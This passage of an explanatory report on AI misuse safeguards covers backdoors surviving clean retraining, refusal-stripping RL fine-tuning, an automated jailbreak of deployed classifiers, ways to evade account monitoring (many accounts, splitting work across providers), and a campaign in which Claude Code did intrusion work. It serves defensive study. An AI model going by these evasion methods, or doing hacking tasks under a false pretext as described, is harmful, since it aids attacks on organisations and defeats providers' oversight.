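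Repair is less reliable against backdoors. Li and colleagues describe backdoors in AI agents that remained almost as effective after further training on clean data. The clean examples don't meet the attacker's condition, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the condition is met. An audit that identifies the condition could help, because the provider could then include it in the repair examples and rerun the adapted test afterwards.

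In fine-tuning by reward, the customer can define how the grader scores the model's answers, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, so the provider has to inspect the grader as well as the data. Microsoft (2026) removed the refusals of 15 open models using one fairly mild prompt and a grader that rewarded compliance, without any sample answers. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that OpenAI restricts which graders customers can use and applies moderation by default.

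## 2026: monitoring accounts, limiting access and rating severity

An auditing agent judges everything in a customer's fine-tuning job together, and a provider can judge a customer's prompts the same way. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives providers a good reason to do so. It describes an automated attack that used random-looking text to get past two leading deployed classifiers. The attack needed 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 for OpenAI's, and it triggered many flags along the way.

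The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. So many flags would probably have got a standard account banned long before the search finished. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter write-up of the work, warns that better classifiers alone may not stop this kind of search. It recommends batch-level monitoring, in which the provider judges many exchanges or flags together. Both companies have since added measures against this particular attack.

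A classifier that checks exchanges one at a time blocks a query without recording it, so the attacker can send another. If the provider records blocked queries, each one adds to the evidence against the account.

### A threshold on flags

Suppose a provider suspends any account that collects ten flags in a month. If flags are independent and an account expects m of them, the chance that it reaches ten is

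1 − Σ e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!, summed over k from 0 to 9.

The accounts below are made up, except that the last one sends as many queries as the search against Anthropic's classifier.

| Account | Queries in a month | Share flagged | Expected flags | Chance of reaching ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | about 1 in 9 million |
| Company with a busy chatbot | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | practically certain |
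| Security researcher | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | over 99% |
| Automated search | 660,000 | 50% | 330,000 | certain |

With no improvement to the classifier, the search would reach the limit after about 20 queries, or 0.003% of the number it needs. Even if the classifier flagged only 1% of the search's queries, the provider would suspend the account after about 1,000. Among a million ordinary customers, the same rule would wrongly suspend about one every nine months.

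But the rule would also suspend the company and the researcher. A fairer one asks how much better a search explains the record than ordinary use does. If an account has sent n queries and k of them drew flags, the evidence for a search is

(a/h)ᵏ · ((1 − a)/(1 − h))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where a is the share of a search's queries that the classifier flags and h is the share for an ordinary customer. With a at 50% and h at 0.1%, each flag multiplies the evidence by 500 and each unflagged query roughly halves it, so about nine unflagged queries cancel one flag. The researcher's 20 flags cancel against 180 unflagged queries, and she has 980. The company passes even more easily. For the search, ten queries with five flags multiply the evidence about a trillionfold.

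Real flags are less informative than this. A student who rewords one refused homework question ten times collects ten flags in a few minutes, but together they are little more evidence than the first. The provider also has to guess a. If a more careful attacker drew flags on only 2% of queries, the same share as the researcher, only the volume would differ. The attacker's 660,000 queries would still produce about 13,000 flags, so it makes sense to watch both the share of queries flagged and the total number of flags.

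The provider also has to act before the search succeeds. At ten queries a second, 660,000 queries take about 18 hours, so a provider that reviews accounts weekly would find this one after the attacker had finished. Automatic suspension is fast enough, but it would also cut off customers who did nothing wrong. Limiting the account to one query a minute is gentler. The same search would then take 15 months, and someone asking about homework would hardly notice the limit.

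Limiting the number of attempts may help against human attackers as well as automated ones. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Where the count fails

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. Collecting 330,000 flags with no more than nine on each account would take nearly 37,000 accounts. That is expensive, but criminals do buy accounts in bulk, so a provider has to link accounts run by the same attacker. Shared payment details, a shared network address or nearly identical prompts can suggest a link, but they don't prove it. For example, a whole university may share a network address, and a provider that adds up all the flags from that address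 could suspend thousands of students because of one person's search.

An attack that needs few queries is harder to deal with. The text that UK AISI's search found also worked on questions not used in the search. Someone who obtained such a text could use it from a new account and draw few or no flags. Banning the account that ran the search therefore helps only if the ban comes early.

Counting flags adds up weak evidence from single exchanges, so it misses attacks that draw no flags, however long they run. The 2025 fine-tuning attack was built from permitted exchanges and left no such evidence. To detect an attack like that, the provider has to compare the contents of the exchanges.

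An attacker can also divide the work among providers. One company's model might explain a technique, another's might write the code and a third's might correct the errors. No provider would have the whole record, and they would have to share information about their customers to assemble it.

A model with downloadable weights has no accounts to monitor. Account monitoring can make a closed model harder to misuse, but it also gives attackers a reason to switch to an open model that is good enough for their purpose.

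### A spying campaign made of small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

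The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

These jobs were innocent only in a limited sense. In one case, Claude extracted scrambled passwords from a database, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. Security testers do some of this work with the network owner's permission, but a provider can't confirm that permission from the request alone. The 2025 training examples were harder to object to because the provider's rules permitted each one, whoever sent it.

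A strict enough classifier could therefore have blocked many of GTG-1002's jobs one at a time. The classifiers that Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 are meant to block attempts to gain access to a system, move between machines and write code that exploits a flaw. Anthropic accepts that they also block real security testers, which is what GTG-1002 pretended to be.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained. At the peak of that activity, Claude was handling several operations a second, far more than a person could. A long series of scans, password tests and downloads against many organisations at once is difficult to explain innocently. Speed alone wouldn't be good evidence, since honest customers run automated agents too.

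Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Its report doesn't give the number of accounts or flags, so outsiders can't tell whether a simple flag count would have stopped the group sooner. The company also saw only what the group did with Claude, so the report would miss any steps done with other models.

Anthropic has since published many more cases. It examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only the accounts it knew enough about to study in depth, and it found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from scams to biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused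 for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

These numbers count only the attackers whom Anthropic caught. Nobody knows how many it missed, so the numbers can't be used to calculate a detection rate. A rise in bans could result from better monitoring, more misuse, or more customers.

### Privacy

Counting flags requires little personal data, since the provider only has to store a few numbers for each account. Linking accounts requires more data, and an investigation requires the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who review what a user was doing and how, then try to identify the user where the evidence allows.

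People tell chat assistants about illnesses, debts and divorces, so a stranger reading their conversations is a serious intrusion. When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong, so reviewing every flagged account would mostly intrude on innocent users.

A provider can reduce the intrusion by working in stages. It might keep only counts for most customers, store conversations for accounts whose counts are unusually high, and let a person read them only if an automated review also finds them suspicious. But the earliest conversations, which may show how an attack began, will not have been stored. Staging also works badly against an attack split into small, permitted requests, because the counts never rise enough to trigger storage or review. To find such an attack, the provider would have to store and compare the conversations of customers it has no reason to suspect. How much of that is acceptable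 depends on what the model could help someone do, and the case is much stronger for biological weapons than for copyright violation.

### Trusted access and legitimate researchers

The strict cybersecurity classifiers hinder security researchers most, because their daily work looks like an attack. In penetration testing, for example, a company pays someone to try to break into its network. Anthropic expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

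Under trusted access, the provider checks who a customer is and what the work is for, then lifts some restrictions for that customer alone. GTG-1002's operators could simply claim to be security testers, because Claude had no way to check. If they had needed a registered company, a contract with the network's owner and a named person responsible for the account, the lie would have taken much longer to prepare and left more evidence.

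The effect on a detector can be worked out from the base rate. In a made-up example, 100,000 people apply for access to penetration testing, and 100 of them are malicious. The identity check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customers | 100 | 5 |
| Honest customers | 99,900 | 89,910 |
| Malicious share | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 18,000 |
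| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 5% |

The last row assumes a detector that flags 95% of malicious customers and 0.1% of honest ones. The check helps by making attackers 18 times rarer, but that also makes a flag much weaker evidence that a customer is malicious. It would make sense to ask a vetted customer about a flag before blocking anything.

The check also shuts out 9,990 honest people to stop 95 attackers. Many of those honest people would probably be students, independent researchers and people in countries whose documents the provider can't verify, and they would have to use a weaker model or an open one. The five attackers who get through are a particular problem because they now have the model with fewer restrictions. A state-sponsored group might well be among them, since it has the resources to set up a front company or steal the login of a vetted customer. The provider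 therefore still needs to monitor accounts with trusted access, especially for sudden changes in what a customer does.

Researchers who test safeguards have an even harder time, because they are actually trying to jailbreak the model. UK AISI had exempt accounts, but researchers without an exemption may lose access for doing similar work. AI Frontiers describes the whole system for disclosing jailbreaks as broken. Anthropic has opened a programme on the platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

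Providers can restrict fine-tuning in the same way, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-4. Vetting customers would reduce the number of people who could submit a training file with a hidden rule, and the provider would know whom to ask about a file it didn't understand. Vetting wouldn't make the hidden rule easier to see.

### Whether a perfect guardrail is possible

All of these measures leave gaps, and *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that some gap must always remain. Vassilev is a scientist at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the paper appeared in a journal in May 2026. His argument adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

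Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that confirms a statement when it receives a valid proof.

1. Pick a large number n, and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x".
2. There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
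3. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
4. That program is short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is 1,000,000 and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
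5. So a program much shorter than n bits prints x, and the statement the checker confirmed is false. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the steps above. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt would stop every jailbreak, though it would be useless because it would also block every honest customer.

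*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a version of the limit that takes this into account, for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It classes programs as dangerous by what they do rather than how they are written. It proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, so a detector that has to be right about every possible program cannot have both a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can cover all dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many.

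Real chat models limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case, but a complete list of the forbidden prompts could then exist in principle. The obstacle is practical, as he notes, because there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits.

Even a flawless proof that a jailbreak exists would not show how hard it is to find. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but finding it can take very different amounts of time. At one attempt a second, a thief can try all the combinations of a four-digit lock in under three hours, but a twenty-digit lock would take longer than the age of the universe. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof does not show attackers how to find a jailbreak. NIST reports that he advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails whenever one turns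 up, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

### What a jailbreak costs

Researchers have begun to measure that cost. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates that the nonprofit's search needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search failed for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost for those models is above $14,200. For cybersecurity alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok at $24.

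These prices are for one method of searching, and another may be much cheaper or more expensive. UK AISI's queries cost only about $330 for Anthropic's classifier and $210 for OpenAI's, although they targeted older models than FAR.AI's queries did. Those figures exclude months of research, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. They also exclude the cost of accounts. If an attacker had to buy and manage tens of thousands of accounts, the queries would be a minor expense by comparison, which is the best argument for monitoring accounts even if some attacks get through.

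Working time is a rougher measure, but it takes skill into account. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies says that his team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The time can also vary by subject within a single model. In one case, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. His team had still jailbroken every model it tested, and he expects attacks to become more sophisticated too.

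### Four scores for a jailbreak

A provider that receives many reports of jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and the difficulty of finding a jailbreak is only one factor. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

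| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
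| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating, because a jailbreak that offers nothing new is of little use to an attacker.

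Without this limit, two jailbreaks that call for different responses could get the same total score. One might give an attacker everything the model can do but be almost impossible to find or use, with scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0. Another might offer a small advantage that many people could exploit, with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both add up to 6, but the provider can take some time to fix the first properly, while it has to deal with the second before it spreads.

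The scores can also change quickly. An attack that only works from accounts exempt from bans depends on privileged access, so it would score low for discovery. If someone posted a working prompt online, that score would rise to 3, even if the provider's safeguards hadn't changed.

The framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic noted that no agreed scale existed, and wanted companies and governments to discuss such cases in consistent terms. Its draft uses nearly the same four questions to rate jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Experts can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. Tom's Hardware points out the similarity, though it couldn't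 confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version.

Both scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then would have given an attacker a great advantage. Today every security scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that revealed it would score zero for capability gain.

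The Forum says a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that providers should still handle it under their normal policies. It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. How to read a low score still needs to be settled, because the comparison includes other companies' models as well as security tools. If a freely downloadable model could already do the same work, a jailbreak of a closed model would score zero for capability gain, even if the closed model's safeguards had failed completely.
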